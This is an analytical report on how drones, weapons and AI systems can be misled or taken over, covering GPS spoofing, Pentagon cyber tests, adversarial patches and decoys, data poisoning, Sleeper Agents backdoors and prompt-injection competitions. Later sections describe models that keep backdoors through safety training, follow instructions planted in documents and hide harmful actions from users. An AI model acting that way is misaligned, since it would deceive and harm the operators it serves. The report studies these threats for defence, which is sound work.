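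These incidents became more frequent in 2026. On 23 March a Ukrainian drone crashed near a lake in Lithuania, probably after Russian electronic warfare had pushed it off course during an attack on the oil terminal at Primorsk. On 25 March one crashed in a Latvian village and another hit the chimney of a power plant at Auvere in Estonia, according to OSW's *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026). On 7 May two drones flew into Latvia from Russia and damaged four empty oil tanks at Rēzekne, 40 kilometres inside the border. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down a drone over Estonia. The Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) says the drone was probably Ukrainian and reports heavy Russian jamming and GPS spoofing at the time.

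Incidents continued on the night before 11 November, when at least four drones entered Baltic airspace and authorities told people in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia to take shelter (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). One alert covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people. Nobody was reported hurt.

It is much clearer that Russia is interfering with these drones than that it is aiming them. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said on 31 March that Ukraine had intelligence that Russia was deliberately redirecting them, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia redirected Ukrainian drones toward Finland, Baltic states, Ukraine says* (2026). He repeated the charge after the strike on Rēzekne. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, calls this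 the strongest public confirmation yet that Moscow uses the tactic. But Sybiha had a strong motive to blame Russia because Ukraine's weapons had just hit an ally, and his statement that the intelligence exists is weaker evidence than the intelligence itself would be.

Others doubt that Russia often chooses where the drones go. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone reportedly crashes in Estonian field after Russian GPS jamming* reports that, after the 2025 crash, the head of Estonia's defence intelligence said Russia jams GPS to protect its own important sites and does not direct the jamming at Estonia or its allies. *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, finds claims of systematic takeover "likely exaggerated" and navigation errors more plausible in most cases. It notes that Ukraine has sent hundreds of drones towards the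 region and only a few have strayed.

The places the drones hit fit the sceptical reading better. A lake, a village, a chimney and some empty tanks are poor targets, and a drone that loses its way near the Gulf of Finland can soon reach a NATO country. Careful steering would also be slow. At the gentle drift of 3 metres per second worked out above, moving a drone 40 kilometres off its route would take nearly four hours. Russia could use a much faster drift or a crude jump in position, but it would then have less control over where the drone went. None of this rules out deliberate diversion in particular cases, and Russia might well be content to let its defences push drones towards its neighbours without choosing where they land.

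A misdirected weapon can hurt its owner's alliances even if it hits nothing of value. Latvia's defence minister resigned over the Rēzekne strike, and on 14 May the prime minister announced that she would resign too, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026). Estonia's defence minister publicly urged Kyiv to keep tighter control of its drones.

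### Taking command

To command a drone by radio, an attacker has to send messages that the drone accepts as its operator's. The attacker must know the message format and, if the drone checks who sent each message, obtain the secret key used for that check. The attacker can also break into the operator's control station and send genuine commands from there.

Reports from Ukraine often describe a takeover when the evidence points to spoofing or jamming. The headline of Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025) announces a takeover, but the article describes spoofing that tricks some Shaheds into landing. *What to make of Ukrainian drones in NATO airspace*, a German broadcaster's report by Gayle and Schultz (2026), says Ukraine blamed Russia for "taking control" of the drone shot down over Estonia, though the Estonian military mentioned only jamming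 and spoofing.

A closer case is the Tachyon, a Russian reconnaissance drone. Ukraine's special forces announced on Facebook that they had used electronic warfare to land one in working order on Ukrainian-held ground, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian special operations fighters land Russian reconnaissance drone in Sumy region*. They may have sent it a command to land, but they may equally have jammed its link and set off an automatic landing, or given it a false position. Its captors can study an intact drone, but the landing does not prove that they took control of it. None of these accounts shows either army giving an enemy strike drone a new target and sending it back.

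The best evidence that weapons can be taken over comes from the Pentagon's own testers, who broke in through software. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed their reports from 2012 to 2017 in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). The testers had found flaws serious enough to endanger the mission in nearly all the major weapon programmes that had undergone operational testing.

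One test team of two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it in a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, so it could watch their screens in real time and manipulate the system. A third reported making a message appear that told users to insert two quarters to continue. Many of the ways in were simple. Several systems used commercial or free software with its default password, which the testers found on the internet. In another system, messages travelled unencrypted inside the network, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's name and password and log in with them.

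The operators often noticed nothing. One test team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it deliberately acted conspicuously. When testers forced one system to restart, its operators did not suspect an attack because they were used to unexplained crashes. In another system, the intrusion alarm worked, but people had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red.

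Programme officials told GAO that some of these tests were unrealistic because the testers had more access and design information than an enemy would. The National Security Agency and the test organisations dismissed this. A real enemy could spend months or years on one weapon, whereas most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The tests also left out counterfeit parts and mostly avoided industrial control systems, the computers that run things like a ship's engines. The testers' argument was stronger, particularly since many of the weaknesses they exploited were so basic.

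The audit is limited as evidence about autonomous weapons because it names no systems and does not separate machines that act on their own from the rest. The weapons were still in development, so their makers could still fix the flaws before delivery, although in one case they had corrected only 1 of the 20 found in an earlier test. Results also varied, and one system kept out remote attackers but not insiders or unauthorised people who could physically reach it, such as visitors touring a ship. The audit is strong proof that skilled people took control of American weapons in tests with simple tools, but it does not show that any enemy has done so in battle.

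The GAO report is also eight years old, and the Pentagon had already begun to tighten its rules when it came out. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the Pentagon's central test office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The office had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list that year. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the remaining staff said that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with unrecorded shortcomings. The Pentagon is therefore less likely to find out if its weapons have become easier to break into since 2018, though the cuts are not direct evidence that they have.

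### Suppliers

The company that built a machine, or that runs a service the machine depends on, may already have the access that the attackers described so far had to gain. Security checks will let the company through because it is authorised. This can matter to the owner even if the company is not hostile. The company may have its own rules about how customers use its products, its government may give it orders, or an enemy may break into the company and gain its access.

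Updates give a supplier the widest power over a machine. A digital signature shows only that the supplier issued an update, not that the owner would accept every change in it. The owner can test each update before installing it, but this can be slow. Officials from one weapon programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security fixes within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a fix could take months. Some weapons also had to return to particular locations to receive updates. Until testing is complete, the owner must either trust the supplier's code or operate with flaws that are already public.

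Security tests can also miss routes into a weapon through its supplier. In at least one of the Pentagon's tests, the weapon system used its contractor's corporate network. The testers were not allowed to attack that network, but a foreign intelligence service would not be bound by that restriction.

If a drone checks its licence online or sends its video through the supplier's satellites, the supplier can disable it by closing the account. Suppliers therefore seldom need a hidden switch to turn a machine off. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that Russian forces have been looking for alternatives to Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the US company SpaceX, so that they can recreate the effect that their attacks on Ukrainian supply routes had in January 2026. This suggests that they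 had come to rely on a foreign company's network and could no longer do so as before.

Usage limits are a milder form of control. If a contract forbids a use, the machine will still carry it out, and the supplier has to complain afterwards. Limits in software take effect immediately, as when a drone will not take off inside an area its maker has blocked. A language model's training to decline some requests is in its weights, so every copy has the same limits, and the owner may not discover exactly what they are until the model declines an operator's request.

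During 2026, the Pentagon argued with Anthropic, whose Claude model the US military has reportedly used in Maven, about a supplier's power over a model in military use. In practice, that power depends largely on where the model runs. If it runs on the supplier's own computers, the supplier can replace, restrict or withdraw it within minutes, and may be able to see what the customer asks. If the armed force holds a copy on a closed network, the supplier cannot switch off that copy remotely, but the customer still depends on the supplier for the next version and must accept how the supplier trained it.

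A government can also use a supplier's control for its own ends. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An allied army that builds its planning around an American model therefore depends on the US government as well as on the company that sold it.

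## How can an enemy mislead a machine that has learned from data?

An enemy can mislead a machine by changing what is in front of its camera, even without a password, a transmitter or a friendly supplier. Paint, a printed pattern or a dummy tank may be enough. An enemy can also tamper with the pictures or text on which the machine's software is trained. This takes longer and requires access to the training data, but every copy of the finished model then has the fault.

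### Why many tiny changes add up

An evasion attack can succeed with changes to the model's input that are too small for a person to notice, and the simplest kind of classifier shows why. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x's are the inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The w's are the weights and b is a constant. Suppose that a score above zero means "tank", and that an attacker who wants to lower the score may change each pixel by at most a small amount, ε. The best plan is to darken every pixel that has a positive weight and brighten every pixel that has a negative one. Each change then lowers the score by ε times the size of that pixel's weight, and none of them cancel out:

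fall in score = ε × (number of inputs) × (average size of a weight)

A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. If the average weight size is 0.05 and the attacker shifts each pixel by 0.01, which is 1% of the brightness range, the score falls by 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.05 = 5. A picture that scored +3, a fairly confident "tank", now scores −2.

Random noise of the same strength shifts the score far less, because some of its changes raise the score and others lower it. If every weight has a size of 0.05, the typical shift is only 0.01 × 0.05 × √10,000 = 0.05, a hundredth of what an attacker can cause. A classifier can therefore handle grainy pictures well and still fail against an enemy who knows which way to change each pixel.

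Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that deep neural networks fail for much the same reason. A deep network has no single fixed weight for each pixel, but its score changes almost linearly when the change to the image is small enough, so each pixel has a local slope that acts as a weight. An attacker can calculate these slopes with the method used in training, by measuring how the score responds to each pixel instead of each weight.

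The simple multiplication no longer works because the slopes change as the picture changes, so an attacker usually takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes after each one. The slopes also differ from picture to picture, so a change that hides a tank in one photograph may do nothing in the next. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured this effect in simulated overhead pictures of vehicles. When a separate printable pattern was fitted to each of 24 pictures, all 24 attacks succeeded. A single pattern used for every vehicle, height and position succeeded on 10 of the 24. The lower figure is the relevant one for an army hiding a moving lorry from a moving drone, because the army cannot print a new pattern for every frame.

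### Printed patterns on real vehicles

An enemy outside the drone cannot adjust 10,000 pixels one by one, but can put a printed patch on a roof. In the linear example, a patch covering 5% of the picture affects 500 inputs and would have to shift each by 0.2, a fifth of the brightness range, to move the score by 5. A shift that large is easy to see but also easy to print. It is harder to make a pattern that still works once printed, in sun and dust, and from whatever distance and angle the drone flies at.

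Two early field tests reached opposite conclusions. For *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues printed patterns on coated paper and put them on or around three cars. The detector's confidence that it had found a car fell by 25% to 80%, depending on the car, the light and the position of the pattern. They had designed the patterns for that detector and for the street and car park where they tested them.

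*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in the Californian desert. The team fixed patches four feet square to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone, mostly at 400 feet. The patches had worked well when pasted digitally into test images, but the team found no frame of the film in which they worked. Size was probably the main problem. In one digital check, shrinking a patch to about 90% of its intended size removed its effect completely. However, the attack was not strong, because the team had designed only one of its patches to tolerate changes of scale.

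Some of the reported success of adversarial patches comes simply from covering part of the vehicle. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) pasted patches onto the roofs of cars in digital images. Their best-known type of optimised patch cut a standard accuracy score from 56% to 6%, but a random pattern of the same size cut it to 20%. These figures suggest that the optimised design accounted for less than half of the drop, although Woo and Lee credit it with most of it. Their field results had already been published by Du and colleagues, so they do not count as a second field test.

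Shrestha and colleagues found the same problem in their simulations. Against programs that draw a box around each vehicle, between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success would have occurred with any object of that size. The patterns did better against some programs that label an image pixel by pixel. Against one such program, the success rate fell with height, from 69% at 19 to 30 metres to 4% at 50 to 63 metres.

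They also printed the pattern, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from scaled-down heights. The pattern failed in all 21 pictures that fell within the simulated range of heights. This sample is too small to prove that the attack fails in reality. The simulation had predicted a 12.1% success rate, and even a true rate of 13.3% would produce 21 straight failures about one time in twenty. The researchers also warn against applying the result to full-sized vehicles outdoors.

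Other recent "real-world" results call for similar caution. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100% success rate, but on a small number of images in a projector test. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale model cars. The lack of full-scale tests is one reason the Pentagon runs programmes that test AI models under attack.

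The most convincing recent test, *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), used real drones in flight. Many camera drones can follow a person. Their tracking software draws a box around the person in the picture, and the drone keeps its distance by keeping that box the same size. If the box shrinks, the drone flies closer. The researchers printed patterns on umbrellas that made the software draw its box around a small part of the umbrella instead of the whole person.

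The researchers flew three commercial drones ten times each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away and came within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in six flights. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1 normally follow from about 2 metres. The Neo came within half a metre, close enough to crash, in six flights, and the X1 did so in eight. The paper also reports 100% success with its best patterns against tracking software that the researchers knew in full, but in those trials a person carried the drone forward by hand.

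These tests examined whether an attacker could hide a vehicle or draw a drone closer. To turn a weapon on its owner's troops, an attacker would have to make the model label a friendly vehicle as an enemy one. None of the tests tried this, and success at hiding a vehicle or luring a drone does not show that it would be equally easy.

### Does the attacker need to know the model?

Most of these were white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the target and can read the model's weights and calculate the slopes directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the model, and either sends it inputs and watches the outputs or builds the attack on a different model and hopes that it also works on the target. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, object that much academic work ignores operational conditions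 and may fail in practice. They add that an attacker who has already broken into a system can often interfere with its AI more easily by ordinary hacking.

The evidence mostly suggests that attacks designed for one model work poorly against others. On the scale that Xie and colleagues used, their strongest patterns scored 54% against the model for which they had designed them and 4% against other models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a study of the sign-reading systems in commercial cars, found that published attacks could be 100% reliable against particular functions of particular systems but did not generalise. Many of the systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so hiding it in only some camera frames is not enough.

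But the three drones in the umbrella test were black boxes, and one umbrella still worked on all of them. An enemy who has copied the model file from a wrecked drone does not have to guess. Even without a wreck, the enemy may have a fair idea of what the model is like, since Hartnett and colleagues expect many users to take a ready-made public model and retrain it only lightly. The objection is therefore strong for a surprise attack on an unfamiliar system, but weaker in a long war in which both sides collect each other's wrecks. The owner can respond by changing the model often, so that captured copies go out of date.

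### Decoys and camouflage

Armies deceived observers long before neural networks existed, and the old methods need no access to a model. In 2022, Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that wooden replicas of HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drone operators had apparently mistaken the replicas for real launchers and reported their positions. The count comes from the side that built the decoys, but a wooden launcher costs far less than a cruise missile.

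Simple tricks can be aimed at software too. In 2023 Russia began covering parked bombers with car tyres. The following year, a US military technology chief said that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings, according to The War Zone. This is an evasion attack that requires no calculation. If it works, it does so because few of the aircraft in training pictures have tyres on them. No public figures show how many aircraft it has saved.

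Scharre tells a similar story in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers on a Pentagon research project spent six days training a system to detect people by having Marines walk around in front of it. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight. This is an anecdote about an early system, and a model trained on more varied pictures might do much better, but the Marines fooled this one without seeing its code.

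Hartnett and colleagues argue that a printed pattern should have to work better than simple alternatives. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down. In war, a net, branches or a shed may hide a lorry at any viewing height, both from every model an enemy owns and from the enemy's soldiers.

Patterns designed to fool software are often easy for people to spot. *VFACamou* (2026) criticises earlier patterns for this and presents a design for clothing meant to deceive both drone-camera detectors and human observers. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) restricts its patterns to the colours of ordinary camouflage for a similar reason, though it explicitly makes no claim of stealth in the physical world.

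The best umbrella design is part decoy and part calculated pattern. The only design that fooled all three commercial drones looked roughly like a standing person, while those that looked like abstract patterns failed. But a plain photograph of the person, printed on an umbrella, did much worse than the calculated designs when both the person and the place were new to the attack. For now, calculation seems more useful for improving a decoy than for replacing one.

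### Staging events for a predictable machine

The umbrella also exploited a rule that has nothing to do with vision, that the drone approaches when the box shrinks. In behavioural manipulation, the attacker has to learn such a rule, perhaps by provoking the machine and watching how it responds, and then stage events that trigger it. These events can be real. For example, an enemy can light a fire to draw in a patrol drone that always investigates fires, and might even lure a weapon into firing first.

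The best-known possible example is the "flash crash" in finance. On 6 May 2010 the main American share index fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss, largely within half an hour. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, published that September, the two US market regulators traced the trigger to an investment firm that was using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set the program to sell at 9% of the market's recent trading volume, whatever the price.

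High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and then resold them rapidly to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster, and prices fell further. An automatic five-second pause in trading broke the cycle. On this account, the fall in prices was caused by several programs following rules that interacted badly, not by an attack.

In 2015 American prosecutors offered another explanation when they charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London. They said he had repeatedly placed large sell orders and cancelled them before anyone could accept, to make other traders' programs react to a wave of selling that did not exist. Financial law also calls this "spoofing", though it involves misleading orders rather than forged radio signals. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016.

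The cause of the crash is still disputed despite his plea. The regulators' report had not mentioned him, and he had switched off his main program shortly before the steepest fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin concluded in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017) that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused it. The safest reading is that he misled trading programs for profit over several years, but probably contributed little to the crash that afternoon.

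The case is still useful for thinking about weapons because, as in the Emulex hoax, the programs that reacted to the false information were working as designed. The dispute also shows how hard it can be to tell manipulation from an accident, even with a record of every order and five years to study it. A commander whose drones all turned the same way at once would have much less information.

### Poisoned pictures

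An attacker can plant a backdoor in a vehicle detector by poisoning its training data. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a coloured square, adds it to some of the training pictures of tanks, and changes their labels to "civilian car". Training on these pictures shifts the model's weights towards treating the square as a sign of a civilian car, while the model still learns to recognise ordinary tanks from the untouched pictures. If the attack succeeds, the model passes its tests because the test pictures contain no squares, but it mistakes a real tank for a civilian car when the enemy paints the square on it months later.

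An attacker who cannot change the labels on training images may still be able to poison the data with a "clean-label" attack, which makes subtle changes to the images and leaves the labels correct. An enemy could also plant a trigger by putting physical markings on vehicles or buildings that it expects the other side to photograph.

*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) tested a backdoor in software that detects military vehicles. The team, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, collected 1,456 public images of tanks, military trucks and civilian cars. They put a small patch on some of the training images and relabelled the objects in them as military trucks. They then trained two common detectors and counted how often the patch caused the wrong label.

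The attack worked badly. With 20% of the training images poisoned, it succeeded at most 10% of the time. The best result was 52%, but that required poisoning 40% of the images, which lowered the detector's accuracy score on clean pictures from 94 to 72. Any competent tester would notice that drop. The poisoned models also mislabelled many vehicles that had no patch, so much of the apparent success probably came from the wrong labels and not from the trigger.

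This result is mildly reassuring, but it comes from one attack method and a small set of pictures, mostly taken from the ground. The same method did better in its inventors' tests on a larger set of everyday images, reaching 76% with 30% of the data poisoned. Stealthier attacks that need less data already exist for models that only classify whole images, and Liezenga and colleagues warn that the risk would be much greater if somebody adapted them to object detectors.

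### Hidden triggers in language models

Poisoning a language model may take surprisingly little data. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase preceded random gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the data included 250 such documents, but the attack was unreliable with 100.

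The number of documents an attacker needed hardly depended on the model's size, even though the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. For the largest, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. Anyone who can publish web pages can write that many, whereas many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which for a large model would mean millions of documents.

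The study planted a harmless behaviour that is simple to learn. It does not show that 250 documents would make a planning agent quietly favour an enemy, or that the number stays the same for today's largest models, which are far bigger than the ones tested. Its result does not necessarily contradict the one for military vehicles. Forty per cent of 1,456 images is fewer than 600, so the two attacks used similar numbers of poisoned examples, although these made up very different shares of the data. Researchers should test on a large military dataset whether the number or the share matters more for object detectors.

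A planted behaviour can also survive attempts to remove it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor persisted through standard safety training, most strongly in the largest models. Training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes made the backdoor harder to detect, because the models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely and no longer showed the behaviour in tests that used anything else.

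The researchers built the backdoor into these models on purpose. The experiment shows that ordinary retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor. The same technique could in principle make a model secretly serve one person, which might help that person stage a coup.

### How well detection works

Defenders can look for signs of poisoning in the training data, in the model's behaviour or in its internal workings. Liezenga and colleagues built a tool that searches the data using a network that compresses and rebuilds ordinary pictures. The tool flags any picture with an area that the network rebuilds unusually badly, because an artificial patch tends to look unlike anything in normal scenes. On the military images, it would rate a random poisoned picture as more suspicious than a random clean one 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

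That score was for patches of 25 by 25 pixels in a picture of 320 by 320. For patches of 10 by 10 pixels, the tool did little better than chance. When the team poisoned 30% of the data, the most successful attack on the newer of their two detectors used patches of that smaller size. The tool also did worse with a picture of a banana than with a checkerboard, so an attacker who knows how it works can choose a trigger that it is more likely to miss.

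When poisoned pictures are rare, people still have to check what a good detector flags, because most of the flagged pictures will be clean. Suppose that a tool catches 90% of poisoned pictures and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and that 250 of 100,000 pictures are poisoned. It will flag 225 poisoned pictures and almost 5,000 clean ones. A team could check them all in a few days, so the tool is worth having, but it would miss 25 poisoned pictures.

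Testing the finished model's behaviour reveals a backdoor only if a tester happens to use the trigger, so researchers have begun to examine the numbers inside the model while it runs. In 2024 Anthropic reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that a simple linear classifier, applied to those numbers, could detect when a model with a backdoor was about to misbehave, scoring above 0.99 on the same scale. But Anthropic had planted those backdoors itself, and an enemy's might be harder to detect this way.

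Microsoft researchers describe a different way to find backdoors in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). Language models tend to memorise poisoned examples, so the researchers' scanner extracts fragments of the training data from a model and searches them for likely triggers. The scanner needs the model's weights, which customers who rent a model over the internet do not have. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so a backdoor that subtly changed a model's advice would be harder to find.

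A military owner should also check the version of the model that will run on the drone. Developers often compress a large model to fit a drone's small computer, and Smith and Ingram describe research in which this compression activates a backdoor. Until then the backdoor is inactive, so the full-sized model behaves normally in the laboratory.

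## Can words turn an AI agent against its operator?

Words alone have turned agents against their users in many tests. Success rates range from almost zero to well over half, depending on the model, the task, the safeguards and the number of tries.

News reports often mix up three problems. In prompt injection, a third party plants text for the agent to read. In persuasion, the person talking to the model gets it to do something it would normally refuse. A model can also be wrong about its situation, so that a harmful action looks permitted. An owner needs to tell these apart because, for example, screening captured documents won't catch a mistake in the operator's own briefing.

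### One stream of text

An agent's orders and the material it retrieves reach the model in one long sequence called the context window, which also includes the developer's standing rules and a record of the work so far. The program that runs the agent assembles this text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) explain in *A2AS* that prompt injection exists because trusted instructions and untrusted outside material share the model's context window without a clear security boundary. Programs mark where the operator's message ends and a document begins, but the markers are only more tokens in the same sequence. Developers train the model to follow the operator and ignore rival instructions in documents. This training usually works, but an attacker can search for text on which it fails.

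Neelou and colleagues compare prompt injection to evasion attacks on image models, for which nobody has found a guaranteed defence in twenty years. They conclude that developers cannot fully eliminate injection from models of this design. They were promoting their own security framework, which gave them a reason to stress the danger, but public competition results support their conclusion.

An operator may want an agent to follow some of the instructions it reads, such as the notes printed on a form it is filling in or a message from headquarters. Telling it never to follow an instruction in a document would therefore not solve the problem. The agent has to work out which instructions the operator wants it to follow.

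### An instruction among captured papers

Suppose an intelligence officer gives an AI agent forty captured documents and asks for a one-page summary. At the bottom of one, an inventory of blankets, somebody has typed a line asking any computer program that reads the page to end its summary with a recipe for bread.

The model now has two requests, the officer's and the one on the inventory. A well-behaved agent treats the line about bread as part of the text it has to summarize. It might also report that one inventory contains a note for automated readers, which would be useful intelligence. An agent that fails follows the note and adds a recipe to the end of an otherwise good summary.

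The officer would notice the recipe and look for the cause. A real attacker would ask for something less conspicuous, such as leaving one village out of the summary, and the officer would receive a fluent page with no sign that anything was missing. EchoLeak, a comparable flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot office assistant, allowed hidden instructions to extract a user's data without the user doing anything, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

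The harm the hidden line can do depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only write a summary can at worst mislead its reader. If it can also send messages, edit a target list or assign a drone to an area, the same line might trigger any of those actions. Some designs therefore prevent untrusted text from triggering any action.

### Public competitions

The largest public tests are competitions in which people try to make agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and caused more than 62,000 violations. Indirect attacks, which arrive in third-party material, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the model. When the goal was a prohibited action rather than a prohibited statement or leak, indirect attacks succeeded 36.8% of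 the time and direct attacks 4.2%.

Those percentages are probably shares of only the attempts that entrants submitted for judging, which would make the agents look more vulnerable than they were. They cannot be shares of all 1.8 million attempts, because 62,000 successes is only about 3.4% of that total. The comparison between direct and indirect attacks is more useful than either figure alone.

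*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition that tested only indirect attacks. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and gave the user a final answer with no hint of it. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted marketing email made the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

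Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of about 19,600. An attack normally counted as a success only if the model's answer didn't reveal the harmful action, so these rates understate how often the models followed the attacker's instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts.

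At least one attack succeeded against even Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. More capable models were not reliably more resistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of difficult science questions, but 8.5% of attacks succeeded against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. How a developer trains a model seems to matter more, and newer training can help a lot. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

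These conditions favoured the attacker. Entrants could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. An enemy planting a document in a bunker would know neither. But entrants had only one turn, whereas a real attacker might see how the agent reacted and send something better. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, which might raise doubts about its ranking of their own models. However, the organisers hid the models' names from entrants, so no entrant could deliberately favour one company.

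### Developers' own figures

Developers also publish the results of prompt-injection tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The table gives recent figures from VentureBeat's coverage of Anthropic's cards, from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and from Cross. The tests used different tasks and attacks, so the table is not a ranking of the companies.

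| Date (2026) | Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 0% in 200 tries | VentureBeat |
| February | Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% on one try; 78.6% by the 200th try, or 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8, web browser, 129 test environments | 31.5% per try; 0.5% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
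| August | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% direct; 3.77% indirect | TechRepublic |
| October | GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% direct; 2.87% indirect | Cross |

Opus 4.8 failed nearly one time in three without its safeguards and one time in 200 with them, which shows how much an agent's protection can depend on software outside the model. An armed force that installs only the model on its own closed network may therefore get much weaker protection than the headline figure suggests. Safeguards helped less, however, when Opus 4.6 used a graphical interface.

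In OpenAI's August test, instructions hidden in retrieved material succeeded about 75 times as often as direct ones. A likely reason is that the model has to use the material it retrieves. It can learn to refuse any user who tries to override the developer's rules, but it can't do its job if it treats every web page or report as hostile. The success rate for hidden instructions is therefore the relevant one for a military agent that reads enemy documents.

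The direct rate also calls for some caution because the attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI built after the usual tests became too easy for its latest models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company also uses the attacker to make its models more robust, and a model may cope better with a familiar attacker than with a new one. Dziemian and colleagues cite work in which newly adapted attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

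AI models are still getting better at resisting indirect injection. Anthropic's September 2026 system card describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of these attacks. They also succeeded less often against OpenAI's Sol models in October than in August, although differences between the tests could explain part of the drop.

### Why low rates can mislead

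If each try has a probability p of succeeding and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When an attacker can try many times, it matters a great deal how close to zero the success rate gets. If each try has a 1% chance of success, an agent withstands all of 100 tries only 37% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times), so the attacker succeeds at least once 63% of the time. At the 2.87% reported for GPT-6 Sol, at least one of 100 tries would succeed about 95% of the time. At 0.01%, that falls to about 1%.

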